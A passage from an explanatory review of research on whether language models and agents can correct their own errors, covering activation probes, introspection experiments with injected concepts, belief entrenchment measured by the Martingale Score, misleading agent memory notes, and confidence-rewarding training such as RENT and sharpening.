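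Reasoning models already do much of this checking in their chain of thought, where they can question a step, go back and try another approach. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. A negative blind spot means they did better when the error was in their own reply. Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own reply 4.5% of the time without long reasoning and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" when long reasoning was off raised the recovery rate to 79.3%.

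For such models, reviewing the final answer often adds little. Revision raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard from 84.0% to 85.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Its accuracy on satisfiability problems, where answers are easy to check, rose from 97% to 100%. Tie and colleagues also found that extra rounds of correction took more time but left DeepSeek-V3 close to its original accuracy on most tests. They class DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model because its developers trained it partly on a reasoning model's output. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with much lower accuracy on several of the tests, improved more.

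The gains are small partly because these models start with fewer errors, and perhaps also because the remaining errors have already survived one round of checking. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike fits the second explanation, since a model that keeps arriving at the same wrong answer is likely to approve it on rereading. Neither explanation was tested directly in these experiments. A direct test would need to count how many answers were repaired and how many were spoiled at different lengths of reasoning.

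Reasoning models learned from external feedback how to check their answers without it. Their developers typically train them on problems with known answers and reward them for reaching the right one, as Tsui points out. This rewards corrections that lead to the right answer and penalises those that replace it with a wrong one. The method works best where answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics and programming, so a model's skill at checking may not extend to questions where nobody could give it that feedback.

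## What can a model learn about its errors by looking inward?

A model that rereads its answer sees only the text it wrote. The activations that produced the text contain more information, which may include doubts or knowledge that the answer leaves out. A model can correct itself by inspecting them only if they differ between right and wrong answers, it can report the difference, and it can use the report to improve its answer. Experiments suggest that a model may be unable to report a difference that exists in its activations, or may report it and still fail to improve the answer.

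### Do activations show whether an answer is right?

Researchers use probes to look for differences between a model's activations when it answers correctly and when it answers incorrectly. To train a probe, they have the model answer many questions, record its activations as it writes, and mark each answer against the known correct one. The probe learns which activations tend to accompany right answers. It can then predict whether new answers are right without any new labels, but its predictions still depend on the labels used to train it.

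Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in four Mistral and Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters. The signal was strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

The table gives AUROC scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, mathematics and Winobias, a set of questions about which person a pronoun refers to. Tan and colleagues used the same measure for semantic entropy. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

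| Source of the score | Trivia | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four token-probability measures | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true (better of two versions) | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On Winobias, the probe used the model's activations to separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well, but asking the model whether its answers were right was useless.

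The probe at the end of the question did fairly well before the model had written any of its answer, so probes may partly detect how hard a question is. Ghosh and colleagues found that the words of a question often predict disagreement as well as early activations do, which supports this interpretation. But difficulty can't fully explain the probes' success, because they could also be used to choose between different answers to the same question, as described below.

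### Does the signal carry over to other tasks?

An agent without labels for its current task would have to use a probe trained on another task. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, a 2023 study of probes for fabricated content, found that its probes did not transfer between tasks. It suggested that each probe might have learned quirks of its own dataset, in which case training on many tasks together could help, or that there might be no common signal.

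Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a simple measure of token probability, which needs no access to activations. When they did, it was mainly because the two tasks used similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truthfulness in several ways, each tied to a kind of skill.

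Their measure of transfer was also generous. If a probe gave higher scores to wrong answers on a new dataset, they counted it as if it had scored the right answers higher. An agent without labels couldn't detect that the scores needed reversing.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trains probes on more datasets and reports evidence of a representation of truthfulness shared across tasks. The two results are compatible, since training a probe on one dataset doesn't favor a general signal over a local one that works equally well there. But finding the general signal requires labels from many tasks, and an agent in an unfamiliar domain still can't check that the signal is reliable there.

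### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

A probe measures a model's internal state from outside. For the model to inspect itself, its own answers must depend on that state, and researchers have tried several ways to test whether they do.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of replies they had not yet given, such as the second character or whether the reply would be an even number. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

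A model might predict its own behaviour by learning general facts about its habits, which another model could learn too. Binder and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o on examples of Llama 70B's behaviour. Llama still predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match. The ability did not extend to long outputs such as stories, or to related tasks such as a model coordinating with copies of itself.

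Binder and colleagues consider the possibility that a model predicts a property of its answer by first computing the answer internally. This would be a real form of access to itself, but it would not help the model much in finding errors. For example, a model that would wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia would correctly predict that its answer begins with S.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran a stricter test by comparing models with their close relatives. They argue that Llama might predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o can simply because the two models differ so much. The 21 open models they studied included pairs that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical one and a slightly altered, ungrammatical one, they measured which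 sentence a model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better.

The models did well on both measures of grammatical knowledge, but the two measures agreed only weakly, with a score of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of closely related models. So the answers gave no sign that the models had special access to the probabilities they used when writing. Unlike the models Binder and colleagues studied, these had not been trained to predict their own behavior, which may explain part of the difference in results.

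### Can a model notice a change in its activations?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's activations directly, so he knew what a correct report would be. To obtain a pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activations when he asked it about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

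Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly, in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make the model talk about the concept as though it were real, or produce garbled text. When the set-up wasn't explained to the model, only 2 of its 50 replies suggested any awareness of an injection.

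Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error detection. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. The model apparently used those activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word. Such a check could catch an unintended word, but it would miss a mistake that matched the model's earlier activations.

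### What later experiments added

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. The models named the correct concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9% of trials, respectively. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". Qwen seems to have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

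Neither model falsely reported an injection in its control trials, but Qwen had only 30 of these trials and Llama had 50. Thirty trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Injection also made Qwen answer yes to odd questions. At one of the better settings, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt that it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections more often than this at the same setting, but at many other layers Lederman and Mahowald could not separate detection from a general tendency to answer yes.

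Some models show internal signs of an injection even when they answer that there was none. Lederman and Mahowald estimated the odds of a yes at each layer in trials where the models answered no despite an injection. In the middle layers, these odds were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but they fell in the late layers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar weakening in the final layers of three models.

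*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of how Gemma3-27B detects an injection. Components in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance and switch off later components that otherwise make the model answer "no". Gemma without the later stages of training couldn't detect injections, since it reported one about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

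Removing the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts left out of its training, without a meaningful rise in false alarms. Models may therefore be able to report much more than they normally do. But researchers were able to train this ability because they knew the right answer in every trial.

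*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what the models detect. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result in the original test, but they often reported an injection in the new trials too. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, they could not tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. Their reports fit a general sensitivity to anything irregular. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach models the distinction.

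They also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. In one, three possible labels described how strongly a model favored a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a text named Rome instead. A classifier that saw only the two city names was right 48% to 57% of the time, and the models were right 42% to 54% of the time. The models could therefore have predicted the labels from the question alone, without using their own internal states.

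Researchers usually compare a concept's pattern with a random pattern of the same size. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) warns that the two may still disrupt the model to different degrees, so a model that notices one pattern more often may be reacting to the disruption rather than to the concept.

A model may not need to represent its own state to correct itself. A simple detector of irregularities would be enough if mistakes triggered it. The injection experiments don't test whether mistakes trigger it, because they vary whether somebody has disturbed the model rather than whether its answer is right. A model that has learned a false fact can recall it without any disturbance.

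### Does explaining an error correct it?

A model may also give a convincing account of its error without judging any better. At the end of 603 sessions of the experiment in which models matched three exam answers to their writers, Lee revealed the correct matches and asked the models why they had made their choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5 and 2 of 114 for GPT-4o. Yet DeepSeek was the least accurate and most confident of the six models.

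The study shows only that, on one narrow task, a good explanation of an error was a poor sign of good judgement. It doesn't show that explaining an error fails to correct it, because each session started afresh, so nothing DeepSeek wrote in one could affect the next, and Lee did not ask the models to try again after explaining. The model also may not have been criticising itself each time it used the counted word.

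Another part of the study is closer to a test of correction. Lee told the models beforehand that writers may adapt their style to their audience, for example when a student writes for a teacher. DeepSeek had missed something similar when it took formal writing for a sign of age. The hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but DeepSeek's went from 23% to 18%, which could be due to chance. Since a relevant hint made no detectable difference to DeepSeek, its own explanation might not have helped it either.

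An internal signal can help identify questions that need no more reasoning, even though it doesn't correct the answers. Sharma and Chopra used the entropy of a model's token probabilities after one round of reasoning to decide whether it should continue. In the reasoning models they tested, stopping when entropy was low saved roughly 27% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy stayed the same in their main comparison, but in another it fell by up to two points for the smallest GPT OSS model.

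### Is an internal signal new evidence?

An agent's activations come from inside it, so they aren't new evidence. Like repeated samples, they can't contain more information about the world than the network and the prompt do.

An agent's written answer may contain much less information than its activations about whether the answer is right. An agent that has only the answer can therefore learn something from a reading of its activations, much as it can from finishing a calculation. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a probe flags 32 of its 40 wrong answers and 12 of its 60 right ones. Only 27% of the 44 flagged answers are right, compared with 86% of the other 56. The agent should adjust its credences to match, just as it would after a report from somebody else.

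To make that adjustment, the agent has to know how often the probe flags right and wrong answers, and those rates come from labels. The agent therefore relies on evidence gathered earlier to interpret the reading, as it does when it recalibrates from a track record, even though the reading itself is not new evidence. If the probe instead flagged 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones on a new task, the agent would become less confident in the answers that were more likely to be right and more confident in the others.

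The signal and the answer also come from the same training. Misleading texts that produced a wrong answer may have produced the activation pattern that marks it as reliable. The agent would therefore be wrong to treat the pattern as independent evidence for the answer. Agreement from another person can be better evidence, because that person may have learned the fact elsewhere.

### When inspection can help, and when it can't

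Inspection works best when a model has the right answer but doesn't use it. Orgad and colleagues had models answer each trivia question 30 times and let a probe choose among the answers. This raised Mistral's accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of error. In one kind, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right answer at least once. A majority vote always fails on such questions, so the probe recovered right answers that voting over more samples would have missed.

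The probe was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, and Orgad and colleagues present the result as a diagnosis, not a practical remedy. The gain was minimal on questions that the model usually got right. If the right answer never appears among the samples, a probe cannot choose it, though a low score could still give the agent a reason to withhold its answer.

Inspection can't help when a false belief looks the same inside the model as a true one. Suppose a model learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia just as firmly as it learned that Paris is the capital of France. If the activations behind the two answers don't differ in any way related to truth, a probe will score both alike. If the probe from the example above flags only 20% of the wrong answers in some domain, the same share as of the right ones, an unflagged answer there is still only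 60% likely to be right. But an agent that relies on the probe's usual record will raise its confidence in every unflagged answer to 86%, including the wrong ones.

It is unclear how often real errors are like this. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These probes scored only 0.59 to 0.67, while probes for questions on which the model gave many different answers scored 0.84 to 0.90. Recurring errors thus seem to produce a weaker internal signal, although the test compared these questions with all others, including those with other kinds of error, and not just with those the model answered correctly. Labelled examples of a particular misconception could teach a probe to flag it, but the correction would then come from the labels.

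## What happens when an agent treats its own conclusions as evidence?

If an agent rereads its notes or earlier reasoning and treats one of its own conclusions as a report from an independent source, it counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.60 that a bug is in the parser, or odds of 1.5 to 1. It writes this conclusion down, reads it later, and mistakes it for an independent source that also favours the parser by 1.5 to 1. Its odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a credence of 0.69. Making the same mistake twice more raises its credence to 0.77 and then 0.84, although the agent has learned nothing new about the bug. Given the evidence it had, it would have written the same note whether or not the bug was in the parser, so reading the note should leave the odds unchanged.

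Double counting pushes credences away from 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.31, then 0.23, then 0.16 as it repeatedly counts its own conclusion as new evidence. Its yes-or-no answers stay the same, but its Brier score gets worse. If the claims it holds at 0.60 are true 60% of the time, moving them all to 0.84 worsens its score from 0.24 to 0.30.

An agent can count the same evidence more than once without noticing. It may list five arguments for blaming the parser when three of them depend on the same error message. It may also summarise one test in two files and later mistake the summaries for records of two different tests.

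### Do language models drift toward what they already believe?

An agent that double counts has a later credence that one can predict from its present one, which violates the martingale property. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues measures this kind of drift, which they call belief entrenchment: a systematic tendency of reasoning to move a credence further in the direction it already leaned. They collect many starting credences, record how much each one changes, and fit a straight line:

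change in credence = M × starting credence + constant + error

The score is the slope M, which the martingale property requires to be zero. If M is 0.1, a credence that starts at 0.8 gains 0.06 on average relative to one that starts at 0.2. An agent with starting credences spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score about 0.29 if it counted each of them a second time, as if it were new evidence.

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three tasks. The models forecast real events, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. Some runs had no special prompt. In others, a prompt told the model either to consider that it might be wrong or to argue only for its existing belief.

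When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt had positive scores, and 48 of these were statistically distinguishable from zero. The table shows the average of the individual scores for each task and prompt.

| Task | No prompt | Consider being wrong | Argue for existing belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Reddit opinions | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
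| Paper decisions | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The prompts had the expected effect on forecasting but little consistent effect elsewhere. Across all settings, including debates between two copies of a model, He and colleagues report an average score of 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt and 0.075 with no prompt, a difference well within the margin of error. All three negative scores came from paper decisions where the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief. This is odd, because that prompt should have entrenched beliefs the most.

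These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the drift can build up over several steps. If a score of 0.10 held at every step, a credence that started 10 percentage points above the average would be about 26 points above it after ten steps. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, showed the least entrenchment, but He and colleagues did not study such models systematically.

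### What could a positive score mean?

A positive Martingale Score may mean that reasoning pushed the credences too far, or that the starting credences were too cautious. Suppose a model at first gives 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 to claims that are true 20% of the time. If it then reasons its way to 0.8 and 0.2, its Martingale Score is 2, which is very high, yet its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16. The model violated the martingale property because it should have started at 0.8 and 0.2, but its reasoning corrected that initial error.

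Accuracy can help separate these explanations. In forecasting, He and colleagues found that settings with larger absolute Martingale Scores had higher, and therefore worse, final Brier scores. Their fitted line for step-by-step reasoning puts the Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. Answering 50% to every question would give 0.25. If reasoning mostly corrected excessive caution, more drift should have gone with better forecasts.

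However, the comparison is between different models and prompts, and a weak model might both drift more and forecast worse. He et al. adjusted for such differences and describe the link as causal, but the adjustment can't rule out every other cause. They found no such link for paper decisions, and the Reddit opinions had no correct answers to compare them with.

He and colleagues also compared credences before and after reasoning, and found that the credences after reasoning were slightly closer to the truth on average. This doesn't show that the reasoning helped, because they measured absolute distance from the outcome, which can shrink when an agent becomes overconfident. For the agent that went from 0.60 to 0.84 by double counting, the average distance would fall from 0.48 to 0.43, even though its Brier score got worse. Comparing Brier scores before and after reasoning on the same questions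 would be more informative.

Random error in the first measurement of belief also lowers the score, because a starting credence that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. If such error made up 5% of the variation in measured starting credences, a model with no drift would score about −0.05. The scores could therefore underestimate the real drift.

The scores may also be too high because the credences came from a second model, usually GPT-4o, which gave its own probability after reading each step. A reader who sees one argument after another for the same side may become more convinced, so some of the drift may be the judge's. The ratings of three other models and two people correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but they read the same arguments and may have reacted in the same way.

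The paper decisions also came with reviews and the authors' replies, so some of the change may reflect evidence the model hadn't used in its first impression. Even then, the martingale property rules out predictable drift, but these results are a weaker test of what reasoning does on its own.

### A false note can prevent the agent from seeing contrary evidence

A conclusion an agent writes into its memory can affect its behaviour long after the reasoning behind it is gone. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service, API X, repeatedly time out. The cause might be a temporary limit on requests, but the agent records that API X failed. In later sessions it reads the note and avoids the service, so it never sees the service working and has no reason to change the note.

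The agent may even become more confident if it counts each success by another route as confirmation that it was right to avoid API X. But the other route would have worked whether or not API X did, so its success is not evidence about API X.

A little doubt can be enough to break the cycle. Suppose API X, if it works, would save ten minutes on each of 20 remaining tasks, and trying it again takes one minute. An agent with a 5% credence that it works expects the retry to save ten minutes on average, while an agent that is certain it doesn't work expects only to waste the minute.

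*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026) describes agents that made this kind of correction and agents that did not. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours on a separate copy of a simulated island, with no assigned task. The island and the agents' working text reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes. One agent had recorded as a fact that a certain rock could not be placed. It later tried from higher up, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the island's highest point.

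Another agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues asked the agents to build the tallest tower they could in an hour, and this agent was among the worst. The researchers then deleted every mention of the false belief from its files and compared five runs with the deletion to five without. The agent built significantly taller towers in the runs with the deletion.

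Deleting the note gave the agent no information about how to stack blocks. It probably helped by removing the agent's reason not to place them, so the agent could try it and see that it worked. But Cloos and colleagues knew which note was false, and the agent didn't. When they deleted another agent's true note about how to make extra blocks by throwing the rock, the average number of towers that agent built on a related task fell from six to two. An agent that deletes notes without knowing which are false may therefore lose as much as it gains. It can safely test a doubtful note by trying the action again, but that produces new evidence.

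### An agent can also ignore evidence it already has

In other cases the agent can see the evidence but keeps following its false note. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) found examples in old logs from an agent that used Reflexion, one of the self-correction methods described earlier. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and did household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. After each failed attempt, it wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again.

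The agent wrote reflections on 50 tasks. On 16 of them, at least half of the reflections after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the object the task was about. On one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

The simulation restated the correct task before every attempt, so the agent could have found its mistake without new evidence by comparing its reflection with the instructions. An agent that avoids API X, however, can learn whether the API works only by trying it or by getting information elsewhere.

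To see whether the reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, erasing the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, which had taken it seven and eight attempts with memory. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so it probably lacked the skill for them even without misleading notes.

A follow-up test replaced the agent's diagnosis with information from the record of its failed attempt. A simple program listed the actions for which the simulation had returned "Nothing happens" and the actions that the agent had repeated. The agent received this list before it wrote its next plan. The share of reflections that named the correct object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average share of near copies fell from 64% to 10%. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than it had without memory.

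The new prompt also repeated the task, including the name of the object. Much of the rise to 86% may have come from this repetition rather than from the list of failed actions. Naming the object was also not enough to complete the task. GPT-4o mini, a later model, named it in all 142 reflections under the original method but solved only two of the tasks. Comparisons with the original runs are uncertain because the paper lists between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each of the 16 tasks with the original memory, yet counts none as solved within ten.

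More specific feedback may make such fixed beliefs less common. In other Reflexion logs, Dixit and colleagues found repetitive reflections on 55 of 67 online shopping tasks, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, but on only 4 of 23 programming problems, where the agent could see from a failed test which result was wrong. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

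An agent can also take in some of the evidence in an observation and ignore the rest. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites a summary of its progress after every step. At one point the summary wrongly placed the agent in a bathroom and said a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected its location but repeated the claim about the pot through several more observations of the empty pot. It then made the claim vaguer and finally dropped it without correcting it. The location error also came back later. The researchers selected this single run afterwards, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

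### Storing more than one explanation

Liao and colleagues designed a memory system, BeliefMem, that stores several possible conclusions, each with a number for its strength. In the example of API X, the agent might store both "the service is down" and "the service is temporarily limiting requests". When it looks up API X later, it sees both, so it has a reason to try the service again.

When an observation supports a stored conclusion, the system raises that conclusion's number:

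new value = 1 − (1 − old value) × (1 − strength of the new evidence)

For example, a value of 0.70 rises to 0.85 after evidence whose strength a language model estimates at 0.50. The value can never exceed 0.99, and it drops to 0.25 if a new observation supports a rival conclusion. Liao and colleagues describe the values as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities. Unlike credences in competing explanations, they don't have to sum to 1.

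The formula still allows double counting because it treats every observation as independent. Three timeouts during the same brief outage, each with a strength of 0.70, would raise the value from 0.70 to 0.91 and then 0.97. The value would rise the same way if the system recorded the agent rereading its own note as another observation.

On ALFWorld, an agent with this memory completed 59.9% of its tasks. It completed 28.7% when the system kept only the most likely conclusion on each subject, and 51.8% when the system kept all the conclusions but hid their numerical values. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the alternatives, and a smaller part from showing the values. But the researchers built the memory from expert demonstrations before the test, so this result doesn't show whether an agent can correct a false conclusion of its own.

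In a more direct test of correction, Liao and colleagues found 102 false entries that the agent would readily retrieve without seeing the correct conclusion. They then updated the memory ten times for each, choosing at random between observations that supported the correct conclusion and misleading ones. The correct conclusion overtook the false one almost twice as often with BeliefMem as with a memory that stored a single conclusion. Because the researchers supplied the observations, the experiment measures how well the memory uses contrary evidence once it arrives, not whether the agent would look for it.

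### Removing an error from the record can make things worse

Deleting a false belief about how to stack blocks does no harm, because the belief was only in the agent's notes. But if the agent has acted on a mistake, deleting the record doesn't undo the effects. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong restaurant for a meal. They froze each task partway through, edited the record of what the agent had done, and let another model continue.

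In one version, the researchers changed the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, although the plan still contained the wrong one. The model then got 44% of the next few entries right, compared with 50% when the record was unchanged. In another version, they left the mistake in the record and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value. With this note, the model got 66% right, compared with 51% with a note of the same length that had no useful content.

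The helpful note contained the correct answer, so the gain from it isn't self-correction. The loss matters more for an agent that edits its own memory. The altered record showed the correct value but also made the work look finished, which may have discouraged the model from checking. The two edits also differed in other ways, including who appeared to have supplied the information, so the experiment doesn't establish why their effects differed.

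Pakhomov and colleagues also tested false reports of success in a simulated set of everyday apps. When a change to a database had not taken effect, models completed 28% of the tasks if they received a success message and 45% if they received a failure message. Models that received the false success message repeated the request in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change had taken effect, so they often seem to have found the problem by looking at the database.

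## Does training a model to be more confident make it more accurate?

An agent that becomes more confident because it mistakes its own note for evidence can recover if somebody deletes the note. Training can make that kind of increase in confidence permanent. If developers reward a model for giving the answers it already favours, they change the network itself, and the model becomes surer of those answers in every later conversation.

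Researchers use reinforcement learning to train models to be more confident. A model answers a question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward, then adjusts the network to make the better-rewarded answers more probable. The reward usually depends on the correct answer, which is an external signal. In 2025, several groups instead used rewards that don't require correct answers. Some are higher when the model gives its own words a high probability. Others are 1 for each answer that matches the majority of the model's answers to that question and 0 for the rest. Zuo and colleagues introduced the majority version as test-time reinforcement learning.

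In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimization, which trains a classifier to make confident predictions on unlabeled examples. If examples of each kind form a cluster, the boundary between two kinds should run through the gap between their clusters. A classifier is least sure about examples near its boundary, so training it to be confident pushes the boundary into the gap. This improves accuracy if the clusters match the true categories. In 2020, a method called Tent used entropy minimization to adapt image classifiers to new images.

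### How much of the gain comes from confidence?

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, applied entropy minimization to language models with a method called RENT. At each token of an answer, the program calculates the entropy H of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when one token is a clear favourite. For an answer of T tokens,

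reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training and after training with each of four rewards. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, GPQA contains doctoral-level science questions, and GSM8K contains grade-school problems.

| Test | Before | Format reward | Random reward | Majority reward | RENT |
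|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.270 |
| MATH500 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| AMC | 0.423 | 0.458 | 0.459 | 0.521 | 0.518 |
| GPQA | 0.311 | 0.338 | 0.342 | 0.346 | 0.365 |
| GSM8K | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.911 |

The format reward rewards the model for putting its answer where the marking program looks for it, whether the answer is right or wrong. This can raise scores because a model loses points on these tests if it writes a right answer in the wrong place. The random reward is assigned by chance, and it did about as well as the format reward. Only the gain beyond these two columns suggests that rewarding confidence improved the model's reasoning. On MATH500, RENT gained 6.1 percentage points, of which the format reward accounts for 1.2. On AIME, it gained 16 points, of which the format reward accounts for 4.6.

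The 16-point gain on AIME is the most impressive result but also the least certain, because the test has only 30 problems and the gain amounts to about five more right answers. The majority reward did about as well as RENT on MATH500 and AMC but gained only 6 points on AIME.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested their models on the same questions they trained them on, except for GSM8K, which has a separate test set. The models never saw the correct answers, so they could not memorise them, but the other scores show improvement on practised questions rather than new ones. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B gained no more from RENT than from the format reward, perhaps because it was already right 91% of the time. Mistral-7B had more room to improve. RENT raised its accuracy from 0.381 to 0.492, compared with 0.393 for the format reward, so the benefit can carry over to questions outside the training set.

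### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what such rewards do to a model's probabilities. (This is not the group that devised the Martingale Score.) Their main example is the majority reward. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the old model. Suppose the majority answer has probability p before an update and q after it. The best value of q maximises

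q − β × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first term is the average reward. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

The update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time, so three updates raise a probability of 0.60 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Evidence would change an agent's credence in the same way if each new piece were 2.7 times as probable when the majority answer is right as when it is wrong. But the agent has received no evidence, and the formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

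In practice, each training step goes only part of the way to the best value of q. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer still approaches 1, as long as every step raises that probability and the majority answer never changes. The trained model then gives in one attempt the answer that a vote over many samples would have given before training. They call this sharpening, and show that the other confidence rewards have a similar effect.

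Sharpening can raise accuracy without correcting any of the model's favourite answers. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-no questions, gives its favourite answer to each a probability of 0.6, and has the right favourite on 60 of them. If it samples one answer to each question, it gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% right on average. Once training has raised every 0.6 to 1, it gets 60% right. But its probabilities were perfectly calibrated before training, and now it is certain of 40 wrong answers, so its Brier score has worsened from 0.24 to 0.40.

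### Knowledge that is hard to reach

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, had earlier proposed sharpening as a general account of how models improve without feedback. They accept that, because of the data-processing inequality, training a model on its own output can't give it information it lacks. But the training can make information the model already has easier to use.

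In the paper's main example, the reward is the probability that the original model gives to a whole response. A model can easily calculate this probability for a given response, but finding the most probable response can be very hard. Suppose a model begins its response with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 0.30. After B, one continuation has a 90% chance, so that response has a probability of 0.36. A program that always picks the most probable next token starts with A and misses the most probable response. This method is certain to find the most probable response only if that response has a probability above one half, and training can raise it to that level.

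With the penalty described above, the best update raises the probability of each response to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is temperature scaling with a temperature below 1, applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. If β is 1, the temperature is one half.

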